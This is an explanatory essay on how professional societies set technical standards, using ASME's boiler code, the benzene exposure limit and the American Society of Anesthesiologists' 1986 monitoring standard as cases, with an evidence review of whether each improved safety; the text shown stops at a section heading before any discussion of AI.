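# How Professional Societies Have Set Standards for New Technologies, and What Their Record Suggests for AI

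## What is a professional society, and how does its standard come to bind anyone?

A professional society is an organization of individual practitioners in one occupation, such as doctors, engineers or actuaries. Most publish journals and hold conferences. Many also write rules on how members should carry out a task, or on what a machine must be able to do before anyone relies on it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880 and issued its first standard in 1884. It now has over 500, covering boilers, cranes, elevators, nuclear components and other things, according to its StandardsPortal profile, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers*. The American College of Radiology (ACR) does similar work for medical imaging.

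Neither body can fine anyone or shut down a workplace, and what they publish is formally advice. Yet a company that ignores ASME's boiler code breaks the law in much of the United States and Canada. Legislatures, courts, insurers and large buyers give a society's standards their force.

### Other bodies that write rules

A trade association's members are companies, while a professional society's members are people. The American Petroleum Institute, the trade association for the US oil industry, maintained about 350 standards at the time of *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990), a comparison of private and public rule-making in the United States. A licensing board is an arm of the state. The Medical Board of California, for example, decides who may practise medicine there and can take the licence away, which no society can do. Government regulators write rules that are binding from the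 day they take effect, and they send inspectors to check compliance. The most important regulator in what follows is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety.

Other organisations work only on standards. ASTM, once the American Society for Testing and Materials, takes members from any trade and publishes thousands of specifications for materials and products. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves standards from other bodies that have followed its procedures, but writes none itself.

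In practice, professional societies can be hard to distinguish from government agencies and industry groups. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists is a private society, though its name sounds like a federal agency's. ASME's members join as individuals, but many of the people on its committees work for firms that make or buy the equipment.

Societies produce two main kinds of document. A practice guideline, which the ACR calls a "practice parameter", is written advice on how members should do a task. A technical standard sets measurable requirements for equipment or its performance, such as a minimum image quality or a maximum dose.

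### From proposal to vote

The American College of Radiology's *Practice Parameters and Technical Standards Development and Revision Handbook* describes a typical process. Any member may propose a document. The proposal form, *Practice Parameters and Technical Standards*, includes questions about whether the medical procedure is in widespread use across the country, both inside and outside academic centres, and whether it has been in clinical use for at least three years. These questions favour technology already in routine use.

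If the American College of Radiology accepts the proposal, it forms a writing committee of at most twelve people, with seats split equally between the college and up to three partner societies. The committee reviews the literature and finishes a draft by July. In August the college sends the draft to all its members and the partner societies for at least six weeks of comment. For the documents due in 2026, the college's *Field Review* notice set a comment period of 4 August to 26 September 2025. A second committee, which includes the drafters, the commenters and the college's legal staff, then works through the objections, often in a single conference call of about an hour.

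The council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) votes on a draft at its annual meeting in spring. It can adopt the text, amend it or send it back, and an adopted document takes effect on 1 October. The whole cycle takes 24 months, according to *ACR Practice Parameters and Technical Standards*, the college's slide presentation of the timeline. The college reviews each document every five years and can retire one if the procedure it covers has gone out of use.

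Bodies that want ANSI's approval must let in more outsiders. Under ANSI (2025), whose rules ANSI (2026) leaves unchanged, anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, and a developer may not make voting conditional on membership of the society. A committee that writes safety standards is customarily considered balanced if no single interest category, such as producers or users, holds more than a third of the seats. The committee must try to resolve every objection and explain its decision to the objector, who can then appeal on procedural grounds. Approval requires "consensus", which in ASME's *Standards & Certification FAQ* means more than a simple majority and less than unanimity. A weakness of these rules is that nobody has to check whether one interest dominates a committee unless an interested party alleges it in writing.

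*Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces balance rules to antitrust law, international trade law, public purchasing requirements and institutional norms. Antitrust law matters because competitors who meet to agree on what may be sold need to be able to show that the process was open.

Most of the drafters are volunteers. ASME's StandardsPortal profile lists over 3,900 of them on 700 committees, drawn from equipment makers and users, insurers, government and universities, while ASME itself puts the number at more than 5,500. ASME does not pay them, so they or their employers bear the cost of their time. ANSI therefore sorts committee members by the business interest of whoever employs or sponsors them. ASME takes no government money for standards work and funds it from sales of the documents and related programmes. Cheit found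 that ASTM similarly drew 77 per cent of its budget from publications.

### How advice becomes binding

The most direct route is incorporation by reference. A legislature or agency names a private standard in a law, usually without reprinting it, and the standard then binds everyone the law covers. The Regulatory Review, a publication on regulatory law, reports that over 24,000 voluntary standards had become binding federal law this way by 2016. That figure probably counts citations rather than distinct standards. In 2026 NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database*, kept by the federal measurement agency, listed 20,562 entries but only 8,719 distinct standards, because several regulations can cite the same document. Some of the 8,719 are the government's own manuals, including the Postal Service's mailing rules. Still, thousands of private documents bind people under federal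 law, and state and city building codes add more.

These bodies earn money by selling their standards, so when a law cites one, a reader may have to buy a copy of the law. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises a recent dispute over this. UpCodes, a start-up, had posted ASTM standards that building codes cite, free to anyone with an account, and ASTM sued. A federal appeals court refused, for now, to order the standards taken down, finding that the posting was probably fair use. It also said that it could not tell how much of ASTM's revenue was at stake, or whether losing it would discourage ASTM from writing new standards.

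Courts can give a society's document weight without any statute. A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, the conduct a court expects of a competent practitioner. Expert witnesses usually supply the proof and may cite a guideline. The ACR's handbook states that its practice parameters are not meant as legal standards of care. The defence can quote such a disclaimer, but the patient's side can still offer the document as evidence of what competent radiologists do. US states differ on when a court will admit it.

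Accreditation is a formal finding, after review, that a facility meets a standard. It matters most when payment or legal permission depends on it. US law requires it of any facility that performs mammograms. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, pays for CT and MRI scans by suppliers outside hospitals only if the suppliers are accredited, so the payment rule has the effect of a ban.

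Private firms can be just as strict. The Factory Mutual insurance group, which dates to 1835, writes loss-control standards for the factories it insures and employs inspectors to apply them. Cheit found that gas utilities generally would not connect an appliance that lacked certification to the industry's safety standards. The retailer J. C. Penney wrote private standards into its purchase orders. Cheit concluded that scores of "voluntary" standards are coercive in practice.

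Licensing is the last route, and it affects individuals most directly. A board can discipline a practitioner whose work falls below accepted practice, and societies strongly influence what counts as accepted. Some states also put a society's rules into their licensing law. Ohio's medical statute, for example, lists a violation of the American Medical Association's code of ethics among the grounds for discipline.

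### The benzene limit

Benzene is a liquid used in motor fuels, solvents and pesticides. It evaporates quickly, and breathing it can damage the blood. By 1948 the evidence on blood disorders was strong enough for Massachusetts to limit it to 35 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. In 1969 a private standard set a limit of 10 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day. According to The Regulatory Review, the American Industrial Hygiene Association, a professional society of workplace-health specialists, wrote that standard, and the predecessor of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) only oversaw the process, though the U.S. Supreme Court later credited the figure to ANSI itself.

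Congress created OSHA in 1970 and gave it two years to turn existing private standards into federal rules without the usual public notice and comment. OSHA adopted the 10 ppm limit in 1971, which made a figure that hygienists had offered as advice binding on employers across the country. It adopted hundreds of other private standards just as quickly. Richard Moran, a former chairman of the commission that hears challenges to OSHA's citations, later complained that many of these standards were meant only as advice and were too vague to enforce.

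In 1974 the government's research institute for workplace health recommended no change to the 10 ppm limit, because every known leukaemia case had followed very high exposure. Two years later it called the link between benzene and leukaemia conclusive and asked for the lowest feasible limit. OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm, first by an emergency rule in 1977 that an appeals court blocked, then by a permanent rule in 1978. The American Petroleum Institute sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. The lead opinion held that OSHA had to show that 10 ppm posed a significant risk before lowering the limit, and that it had only assumed this.

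OSHA brought the tighter limit back later in the decade. As of July 2026, *Benzene* in the eCFR, the online federal code, sets limits of 1 ppm over eight hours and 5 ppm over any fifteen minutes, but it exempts some work, including oil and gas drilling. OSHA's *TABLE Z-2* still sets a 10 ppm limit for the exempt sectors and cites the private document by its number, Z37.40-1969.

A society can revise its standard whenever its members agree, but once a law cites a particular edition, that edition stays in force until someone changes the law. In the benzene case, this took a new rulemaking, a defeat in court and another rulemaking. In the UpCodes dispute, ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards at issue, but the building code still cited the old versions.

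### The case for and against

Practitioners know things that officials do not. When OSHA was created, it had no benzene limit, but the hygienists already had one. Practitioners may also accept a rule more readily from colleagues who work under the same constraints, and the ACR clearly has this in mind when it asks for documents that are "rigorous, fair, and achievable", especially in small and rural practices. Cheit compared four pairs of public and private safety standards and found that the private bodies tended to step in early and keep adjusting, whereas agencies tended to act after a disaster, issue one standard and leave it unchanged. But the private bodies he studied closely were ANSI, the gas industry's testing laboratories, a fire protection association and a product certifier. None is a society of a single occupation, so his findings apply to doctors and engineers only by analogy.

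The obvious objection is self-interest, which takes two forms. Capture happens when those a standard is supposed to restrain, usually companies, gain control of it. Guild interest is the profession's own stake in its income, territory and status, and it can distort a rule even when no company is involved. Cheit found no genuine consumer representatives on most private committees. Critics also expect a body that needs broad agreement to settle on whatever its least willing member will accept. Cheit's cases only partly support the critics. Public standards were generally stricter, but private ones were sometimes surprisingly strict, and he suggests fear of lawsuits and the wish to keep government out as likely reasons.

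Professional societies have limited power to enforce their standards. A society has no inspectors with a right of entry, the worst it can do to a member is expel them, and it has no power over people who never joined. The wording of a standard can make enforcement harder still. The ACR lets practitioners depart from its parameters according to circumstances and resources, which helps a rural clinic but also makes a breach hard to prove. Moran made much the same complaint about the standards OSHA borrowed.

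### Process and outcome

People can follow a standard without making anyone safer. Process measures record whether people followed a procedure or equipment met its specification, while outcome measures record what happened to people, such as deaths, injuries, and missed cancers.

For example, employers must sample the air workers breathe for benzene, and repeat the sampling at least every year if the result reaches 0.5 ppm and at least every six months if it exceeds 1 ppm. The share of factories that sample on time and the share with readings under the limit are process measures, while the number of workers who develop leukaemia is an outcome measure. In 1975 a factory could have met the 10 ppm limit every day of the year, but that would not have shown whether 10 ppm was low enough to prevent cancer.

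Outcome measures are harder to get. In April 1977 OSHA received the interim results of a study of workers at two Ohio factories. Those exposed to benzene between 1940 and 1949 had developed leukaemia at at least five times the expected rate, but nobody had counted the cases for about three decades. The report also wrongly suggested that exposures had generally stayed below 15 ppm. The study showed that benzene had harmed people, but it could not show how low a limit would have protected them.

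## Did the engineers' boiler code reduce explosions?

ASME's boiler code, the best-known case of a professional society making a dangerous machine safer, probably reduced explosions, but the size of its effect is hard to establish. Boiler explosions killed hundreds of Americans a year when ASME's engineers wrote the code, and they now kill very few. The code probably helped mainly by restricting a kind of riveted joint that cracked where inspectors couldn't see. But insurers were inspecting boilers long before the code existed, and better steel, welding and electric power changed how boilers were built and used over the same period.

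A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. If the shell tears, the steam and hot water escape at once, sometimes with enough force to throw the boiler half a mile. By 1890 the United States had some 100,000 boilers in service, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, ASME's account of the code's origins. Factories typically ran them at 80 pounds per square inch (psi), up from 30 in 1850.

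### From a testing method to a building code

ASME's 1884 testing code gave engineers a common method for running trials on a boiler, but it did not cover how to build one. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866 and inspected the boilers it insured, drew up construction standards in 1888, before ASME had any. The American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted Hartford's standards a year later, as Brennan recounts in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, a history of the boiler inspectors' national body.

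On 10 March 1905 a boiler explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117. The building collapsed on the workers, and burning coals started fires fed by broken gas lines. Massachusetts responded by appointing a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. *The True Harnessing of Steam* credits ASME with assembling the board, but ASME's *Engineering History* credits the state, which is more likely because the board wrote state law.

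Ohio and Michigan followed with their own codes, and a manufacturer who sold boilers across state lines had to satisfy each one. C. E. Gorton, chairman of the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, said he had seen a boiler with 22 stamps on it. Boiler makers therefore had a commercial reason to want one national code.

According to ASME's landmark listing for the code, the proposal came in 1911 from the society's president, Edward D. Meier, who also ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association. That September the society appointed a committee of eight. Three members, including Meier, made boilers, and a fourth made iron and steel. The chairman, John A. Stevens, was a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board, and the other three were an insurance engineer and two professors.

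A second, advisory committee had 17 members besides its secretary. Eight represented boiler makers or particular types of boiler, four came from ASME's railway sub-committee, and only two represented boiler users. The other three were an insurance man, an engineering teacher and a consultant. Neither committee had a member representing the workers who tended boilers. California gave seats to the boilermakers' and steam engineers' unions when it wrote its own safety orders, according to the membership lists in the California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916).

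The committee submitted its final text in February 1915, though the code was titled the 1914 edition. In its covering letter, the committee wrote that the main object was safe boilers, but that the requirements would not cause "undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice". It aimed to bring the worst makers up to what good makers already did.

### What the code required

The first edition ran to 114 small pages and began with materials. Plates exposed to the fire had to be made of a purer grade of steel, with no more than 0.04 per cent sulphur, because sulphur makes steel brittle. The mill had to test a sample from every plate by pulling it apart, and had to bend two more samples through 180 degrees, one cold and one after heating and quenching, to show that they did not crack. The committee copied or adapted much of this from ASTM's specifications. The mill then stamped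 its name, the batch number and the steel's minimum strength into each shell plate, so that an inspector could read them on the finished boiler.

The central design rule set the highest pressure at which anyone could run a boiler:

P = (TS × t × E) ÷ (R × FS)

P is the pressure in psi, TS the strength of the steel in psi, t the thickness of the plate in inches and R the inside radius of the shell in inches. E is the efficiency of the lengthwise joint, meaning its strength as a fraction of solid plate's. FS is the safety factor, which the code fixed at 5 for new boilers.

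The rule can be derived by imagining the cylinder cut in half lengthwise. For each inch of length, the steam pushes the halves apart with a force of 2 × R × P, and the plate on the two sides can hold them together against a force of up to 2 × TS × t. The shell bursts when the two are equal, which is when P reaches TS × t ÷ R. Rivet holes weaken the joint, so the engineer multiplies this pressure by E. Dividing by 5 then leaves a margin for corrosion, hidden flaws and other factors the calculation omits.

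A boiler 60 inches across, made of half-inch steel plate with a strength of 55,000 psi and a joint 80 per cent as strong as the plate, should burst at about 733 psi (55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 30). The code allowed a fifth of that, or 147 psi. If rust thinned the plate to three-eighths of an inch, the allowed pressure would drop to 110 psi. California's draft orders required a safety factor of at least 6 for any new boiler without ASME's stamp, which would cut the original limit to 122 psi and leave the owner with less usable power.

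The code was strictest about the lap seam, a riveted joint in which one plate overlaps the next. Cracks can form where the overlap hides them. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of antique farm machinery, warns that visual inspection and most pressure tests miss these cracks, and that a badly run pressure test can make them worse. The code banned lengthwise lap seams on shells more than 36 inches across and required makers to set the plates edge to edge and rivet a strap on each side. Smaller boilers could keep the lap seam but could not exceed 100 psi.

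ASME left enforcement to others. California's draft orders required an inspector who had passed a state examination to check each new boiler before installation and stamp it. Most working boilers had to be inspected inside and out every year. Insurers could do the yearly inspections in place of the state if their inspectors passed the same examination. Insurers also had to tell the state about any boiler they had refused to insure.

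### The opposition, and how ASME met it

Some engineers and company officials called the code too complicated or too much like regulation, and some boiler makers objected to any limit on pressure. Several railway managers wanted inspection rules different from those for stationary boilers. The angriest critic was John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, who wrote a letter in 1914 protesting what he called propaganda for state control of boiler design. In it he accused ASME of underhand dealing and of trying to sabotage his company and others.

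Parker's suspicion was plausible, since the code's proposer ran another boiler company and fellow manufacturers sat on the committee. Decades later, in the Hydrolevel case, a small manufacturer proved in court that volunteers on ASME's boiler committees had used the code against it. But the drafters in 1914 had consulted widely. ASME's account of the dispute does not record a reply to Parker, but the society did negotiate with other critics. In September 1914 the committee met steel makers, boiler makers and makers of threshing machines, and the following month their associations approved a modified specification for steel plate. The railways had their four advisers, and the finished rules covered only stationary boilers. All 17 advisers approved the text. The committee also asked ASME to set up a permanent successor that would hold hearings at least every two years and revise the rules as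 the technology changed.

Manufacturers in the West feared losing their market to eastern firms under a national code. According to *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, a California state engineer, the state's largest boiler maker built more boilers in the three years after the code was adopted than in the previous ten, and built them 30 per cent more cheaply. The wartime boom may explain part of this, but the code did not ruin the firm.

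### Adoption

California adopted the code effective January 1917 and printed it in full in the state's safety orders, so owners did not have to buy a copy from ASME. In 1925 the state began charging $1.30 for a special edition of the main sections. By 1921 Ohio, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Missouri, New York and Wisconsin also applied the code to new boilers, while Massachusetts kept its own rules.

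Boilers already in use were harder to regulate because scrapping them would have been expensive, and states set different rules for them. In 1921 a lap-seam boiler more than 20 years old needed a safety factor of 6 in Massachusetts, 5.5 in California and 4.5 in Ohio. The same boiler could therefore legally run at a pressure a third higher in Ohio than in Massachusetts. Because boilers last for decades, a rule aimed mainly at new ones could change the average boiler only slowly.

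In 1919 inspectors from several states and cities formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. C. O. Myers, one of its leaders, described it as "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee". The board aimed to have every state accept the same code, inspector's qualification and stamp. By 1924 it had 338 commissioned inspectors, whose decisions under ASME's code had legal force, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

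Legislatures also found a way to keep their laws from relying on outdated editions of the code. A bill before the Maine Legislature required the state's boiler board to follow ASME's code "as nearly as practicable", including later amendments, but this meant that future decisions by ASME's council would shape Maine's rules.

ASME states that 49 US states and every Canadian province have adopted sections of the code by law, but a state can adopt the rules for boilers and leave out those for other pressure vessels, such as tanks and heat exchangers. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Safety Message Urges State Adoption of ASME Pressure Vessel Code* (2009) quotes the head of the federal board that investigates chemical accidents as saying that eleven states did not require the pressure vessel code. The board urged Houston in 2006 to adopt it, but the city had not done so when a heat exchanger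 exploded at a resin plant there in 2008 and killed a supervisor.

### Counting the explosions

The early figures come largely from Hartford, whose journal, The Locomotive, listed explosions one by one. The company recorded 170 explosions and 259 deaths for 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published the following March. ASME gives 159 explosions for the same year. The engineering handbook *Steam* gives 198 for 1887 and warns that many others went unrecorded. ASME reports more than 2,000 explosions in the 1880s. With 100,000 boilers in service in 1890, that suggests roughly one boiler in 500 exploded each year.

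Modern counts come from the National Board and include much smaller failures. The Board recorded 2,686 boiler and pressure vessel accidents in 2000, according to Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase*. Plumbing & Mechanical's *boiler pressure vessel accidents up 24 percent in 2000* reports 14 deaths that year.

| Period | Events counted | Number | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
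| 1880 | Boiler explosions | 170 | 259 | Scientific American |
| 1887 | Boiler explosions | 198 | 652 killed or badly hurt | *Steam* |
| Early 1900s, per year | Violent boiler explosions | 300 to 400 | 400 to 500 | Cook |
| 2000 | Boiler and pressure vessel accidents, large and small | 2,686 | 14 | Bulk Transporter; Plumbing & Mechanical |

Differences in definitions cannot explain a fall in deaths this large. If anything, the table understates the fall, because the later count covers more kinds of equipment and the country had grown. But the last two rows are nearly a century apart, so they don't show whether deaths began to fall in 1908, 1915 or 1935, and each date would point to a different cause.

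People close to the code have not doubted that it reduced explosions. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its rules "outstanding", and *Pressure vessel safety* (Canonico, 1979), an article in a national laboratory's magazine, credits codes and standards for reliable vessels. Arthur M. Greene, who sat on the 1914 advisory committee, wrote ASME's book-length *History of the ASME boiler code*. ASME's praise does not compare the equipment's record with what would have happened without the code.

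### Rival explanations

Insurance inspection is the strongest rival explanation for the fall in explosions, because it started half a century before the code. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (1916), Fitch reported that insurers spent about half their premium income on inspection, and that inspection lowered the ratio of losses to premiums. Between 1906 and 1915 inspectors found 1.69 million defects and classed 184,240 as dangerous. Premium rates started at 1 to 1.5 per cent of the sum insured in the 1860s and averaged under 1 per cent by 1913, before the code existed, though competition and larger policies may explain part of that drop.

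Inspection records from 1915 suggest that a construction code could prevent only some boiler defects. Of the 178,992 defects that inspectors found that year, about 39 per cent were scale or sediment, which build up when an owner neglects cleaning or uses bad water. Only about 1 per cent were bad riveting or plates with separated layers, the kinds of fault a construction code most directly prevents. These counts understate the code's importance, however, because scale usually does its damage slowly, while a failed seam can open the whole shell.

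Inspection had limits too. Farm Collector reprinted an account from the trade journal *American Machinist* of a well-made, well-kept boiler that exploded at its usual 90 psi and killed Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector who had been in the room for no more than five minutes. The only protection against an invisible flaw is to stop people building boilers that develop it, which is the best argument that the code added something inspection could not.

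State rules did not end explosions at once either. In December 1910, more than two years after Massachusetts published its rules, a boiler at an ice company near Pittsfield exploded and killed 17 people, according to US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*. One accident is not enough evidence to conclude that the rules failed.

Railway locomotives are a useful comparison because federal officials regulated them separately. Fitch saw a noticeable drop in locomotive explosions within a few years of the federal rules. Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, examined the federal inspection bureau's record from 1912 to 1940 and concluded that the bureau sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s, at high cost, before progress stalled after 1932. Government inspectors could thus improve boiler safety without a professional society in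 charge. But Aldrich's main finding concerns defects rather than explosions, and the federal rules also covered design and construction, so we cannot separate the effect of inspection from that of standards.

Better steel had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900, while the number of explosions was still rising. Steel alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the later decline, although the rise partly reflected the growing number of boilers. The code required every maker to buy tested steel, so some of steel's benefit was due to the code.

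Makers produced the first welded power-boiler drums in the 1930s and began using X-rays to check the welds. Welded drums have no riveted seams to crack, so welding could explain much of the improvement after that decade but little of it in the 1920s. The code had a role here too, since makers needed a way to certify welded drums under it.

Electric power could have reduced deaths without making boilers safer, because factories that bought electricity could scrap their own boilers. The boilers most likely to be scrapped were small and badly tended. Sawmills and woodworking shops had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880, and Fitch found that their boilers still exploded far more often than those of power and street railway companies, partly because of poor care. But he also wrote in 1916 that electricity had not yet had any serious effect on boiler insurance. If electricity did reduce deaths, it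 did so after the code appeared, when its effect would have overlapped with the code's.

By the 1990s most boiler accidents had little to do with design. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) lists low water, operator error and poor maintenance as the leading causes over five years. In 2000 the board attributed one death to faulty design or fabrication. A successful construction code would produce this pattern by preventing the failures it covers but not the human ones, though better steel and welding would produce it too.

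Comparing states would be a better test, because they adopted the code in different years. If the code prevented explosions, the number per boiler should have fallen first in the states that adopted it first, after adjusting for how many boilers insurers already inspected. This comparison requires counts of boilers and explosions in each state in the 1910s and 1920s, which the national totals don't provide.

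## Did the anaesthetists' monitoring standard save lives?

In October 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted a national standard for monitoring patients during surgery. The standard probably saved some lives by preventing rare accidents in which patients ran out of oxygen. Nobody has shown how many, and anaesthetic deaths seem to have been falling before the standard existed. A large randomised trial tested only one of the monitoring machines and found no effect on deaths or complications.

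General anaesthesia often stops patients breathing for themselves, so a machine or the anaesthetist has to breathe for them, usually through a tube in the windpipe. If the tube goes into the gullet by mistake, or a hose comes off the machine, the brain can suffer permanent damage within minutes. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review of the evidence by Islam and Auerbach for the US government, reports that until the 1960s anaesthetists monitored patients with a blood pressure cuff, a stethoscope and an electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity). Eichhorn, who helped write the standard, recalls in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (2020) that even in the 1980s some practitioners left the room while a ventilator ran, and others did crosswords, glancing round every five minutes or so.

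### The insurer and the Harvard rules

In the mid-1970s US malpractice insurers began leaving the market, and premiums rose several times over. Ellison Pierce, the ASA's president in 1984, recalled in the ASA Newsletter (2002) that anaesthetists in many areas paid two or three times the average for all doctors. He also gave credit to an ABC television programme about preventable anaesthetic accidents, broadcast on 22 April 1982. Its title said that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage. For months afterwards patients arrived in the operating room with questions about the programme.

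Anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of the faculty at Harvard's teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12 per cent of payouts by the hospitals' own malpractice insurer. According to Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *From the Literature*, the insurer's managers asked whether the accidents were preventable, and a committee under Eichhorn reviewed past claims and incidents to find out. Many cases involved a failure to ventilate the patient or supply oxygen. The committee concluded that closer monitoring would have given enough warning, and that the rules had to be compulsory.

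Every department head at the nine hospitals had to approve the rules, with the agreement of most of the clinicians. Harvard adopted them on 25 March 1985 and revised them that July (Gravenstein, 1986, *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring?*). Pierce remembered considerable debate, but Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1986), in *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*, wrote that they had expected resistance and met none. They also wrote that no such standards had existed before. This was nearly right, but a month before Harvard adopted its rules, Arizona's state society had endorsed looser guidelines that let the anaesthetist choose any two of blood pressure, ECG and stethoscope.

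Gravenstein, writing for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, said that anyone looking for scientific proof that a particular set of rules helped the average patient would not find it. He expected the rules to spread anyway, because critics would ask a doctor who ignored them what harm following them could have done.

### What the ASA required

Pierce had prompted the ASA to set up a standards committee, and Eichhorn, its secretary, brought it the Harvard rules before their publication. The society's House of Delegates passed the committee's version easily on 21 October 1986. The text that the American Society of Anesthesiologists (1987) published required:

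- a qualified anaesthetist in the room from start to finish;
- an oxygen analyser on the anaesthesia machine, with an alarm for low oxygen;
- a continual check on breathing, if only by watching the chest or listening to it;
- an audible alarm for a disconnected hose whenever a ventilator breathed for the patient;
- a continuous ECG, with blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes;
- a further check on circulation under general anaesthesia, such as feeling the pulse;
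- a means of measuring temperature close at hand.

The document exempted labour and pain relief, and the responsible doctor could waive some requirements in unusual circumstances, preferably with a note in the patient's record. It fitted on one page, partly because it set no limits for any vital sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Constant Monitoring Required During Surgery*. The committee deliberately called it a standard of care instead of a guideline. In Eichhorn's view, a doctor who wilfully departed from it and injured a patient would certainly lose in court.

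The ASA only "encouraged" the use of two newer machines. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin, usually of a finger, to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in each breath out. Because that gas comes from the lungs, a reading near zero just after the tube goes in suggests that the tube is in the gullet. Eichhorn's *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* reported at the time that the committee had debated requiring both machines. Members thought them too expensive to mandate, and had doubts about their reliability and whether manufacturers could supply enough. Eichhorn later added that the committee had expected to make oximetry compulsory at the first revision, and the ASA did so in 1989.

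| In force from | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | Measured blood oxygen during every anaesthetic, in practice by pulse oximeter |
| 1 January 1991 | A carbon dioxide check to confirm that a breathing tube is in the windpipe |
| 1 January 1992 | Pulse oximetry in the first phase of recovery |
| 1 July 1999 | Continual carbon dioxide monitoring under general anaesthesia, with some exceptions |

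The ASA mostly waited for hospitals to buy the machines. Pierce predicted in 1987 that manufacturers would have sold enough oximeters for every operating room in the country by the end of 1988, and the requirement took effect a year after that. Eichhorn (1990) explained in *Further Changes in Basic Monitoring Standards Proposed* that the committee again stopped short of requiring capnographs because not every hospital had one, and at least one other method could detect carbon dioxide without the capital cost. The committee still amended the standard because misplaced tubes were the cause of catastrophe that safety efforts had apparently reduced least, Eichhorn (1991) wrote in *ASA Standards Amended*. Oximeters would probably have spread almost as quickly without the standard, so the ASA can't simply be credited with a fall in accidents that followed their spread.

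### Eleven accidents in a million

Eichhorn (1989), in *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring*, used the insurer's files to test the Harvard rules. Between 1976 and 1988 the nine hospitals gave 1,001,000 anaesthetics to patients who were healthy or only mildly ill. He found 11 major accidents that anaesthesia alone had caused, and judged eight of them preventable by better monitoring. Only one happened after the hospitals adopted the rules, but the difference between the two periods was not statistically significant, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

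A rough calculation shows why. Pierce (1989), in *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*, put the number of anaesthetics at the insured hospitals since August 1985 at some 280,000, or about 28 per cent of Eichhorn's total. If the rules had no effect, each accident had a 28 per cent chance of falling in the later period, and about three of the 11 should have done so. The chance of seeing one or none is:

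0.72¹¹ + 11 × 0.28 × 0.72¹⁰ ≈ 0.03 + 0.12, or about 14 per cent.

Researchers usually want that figure below 5 per cent. Without the one later accident it would have been just under 3 per cent, so whether a result from a million anaesthetics counted as significant depended on a single case. Pierce, who started his count in August 1985, reported no such accident.

The rules also looked more effective because Harvard wrote them after a number of serious accidents at several of its hospitals, and an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one whatever anyone does. Eichhorn had also helped write the rules he was judging. In the rules' favour, the preventable accidents were all failures of ventilation or oxygen supply, which the monitors detect.

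### The Danish trial

Eichhorn maintains that nobody could have run a randomised trial of the whole standard, because it would have needed enormous numbers of patients and none would have agreed to go unmonitored. But Jakob Moller and colleagues did test one component, the pulse oximeter. At five Danish anaesthesia departments, they randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without one in the operating room and the recovery room.

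In the results, published in 1993, staff with oximeters diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often as staff without them, and gave more oxygen in the recovery room. During surgery, 12 patients with an oximeter and 26 without showed signs that the heart was short of oxygen. But complication rates after surgery were similar, at 10 per cent with an oximeter and 9.4 per cent without, and the same number of patients in each group died in hospital.

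The trial was large enough to detect a reduction in common complications but far too small to detect one in deaths. Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, reports Moller's own analysis that the trial would almost certainly have shown an effect if oximeters had cut all complications by a quarter. But anaesthesia contributed to a death in only about 0.034 per cent of patients, or roughly seven people in the whole trial. Cutting those deaths by a quarter would have meant a difference of about one death between the two groups, and Moller estimated that detecting a reduction of that size would take about a million patients.

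An oximeter can also do little about many of the complications the trial counted, such as infections. The trial did not vary any other part of the standard, such as the rule against the anaesthetist leaving the room.

Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues reviewed all the randomised trials of oximeters in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (2014), published by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found five trials with 22,992 patients, nine-tenths of whom were in Moller's trial. They concluded that oximeters detect low oxygen but found no evidence that they affect patients' outcomes. All five trials took place in countries with high standards of care, and the reviewers thought that oximeters might matter more elsewhere.

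In the Danish trial, 18 per cent of the anaesthetists said that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event. This is consistent with the trial's result. If one in five anaesthetists has had such an experience while treating hundreds or thousands of patients, the benefit may be real but too rare for a trial of this size to detect.

### Lawsuits as evidence

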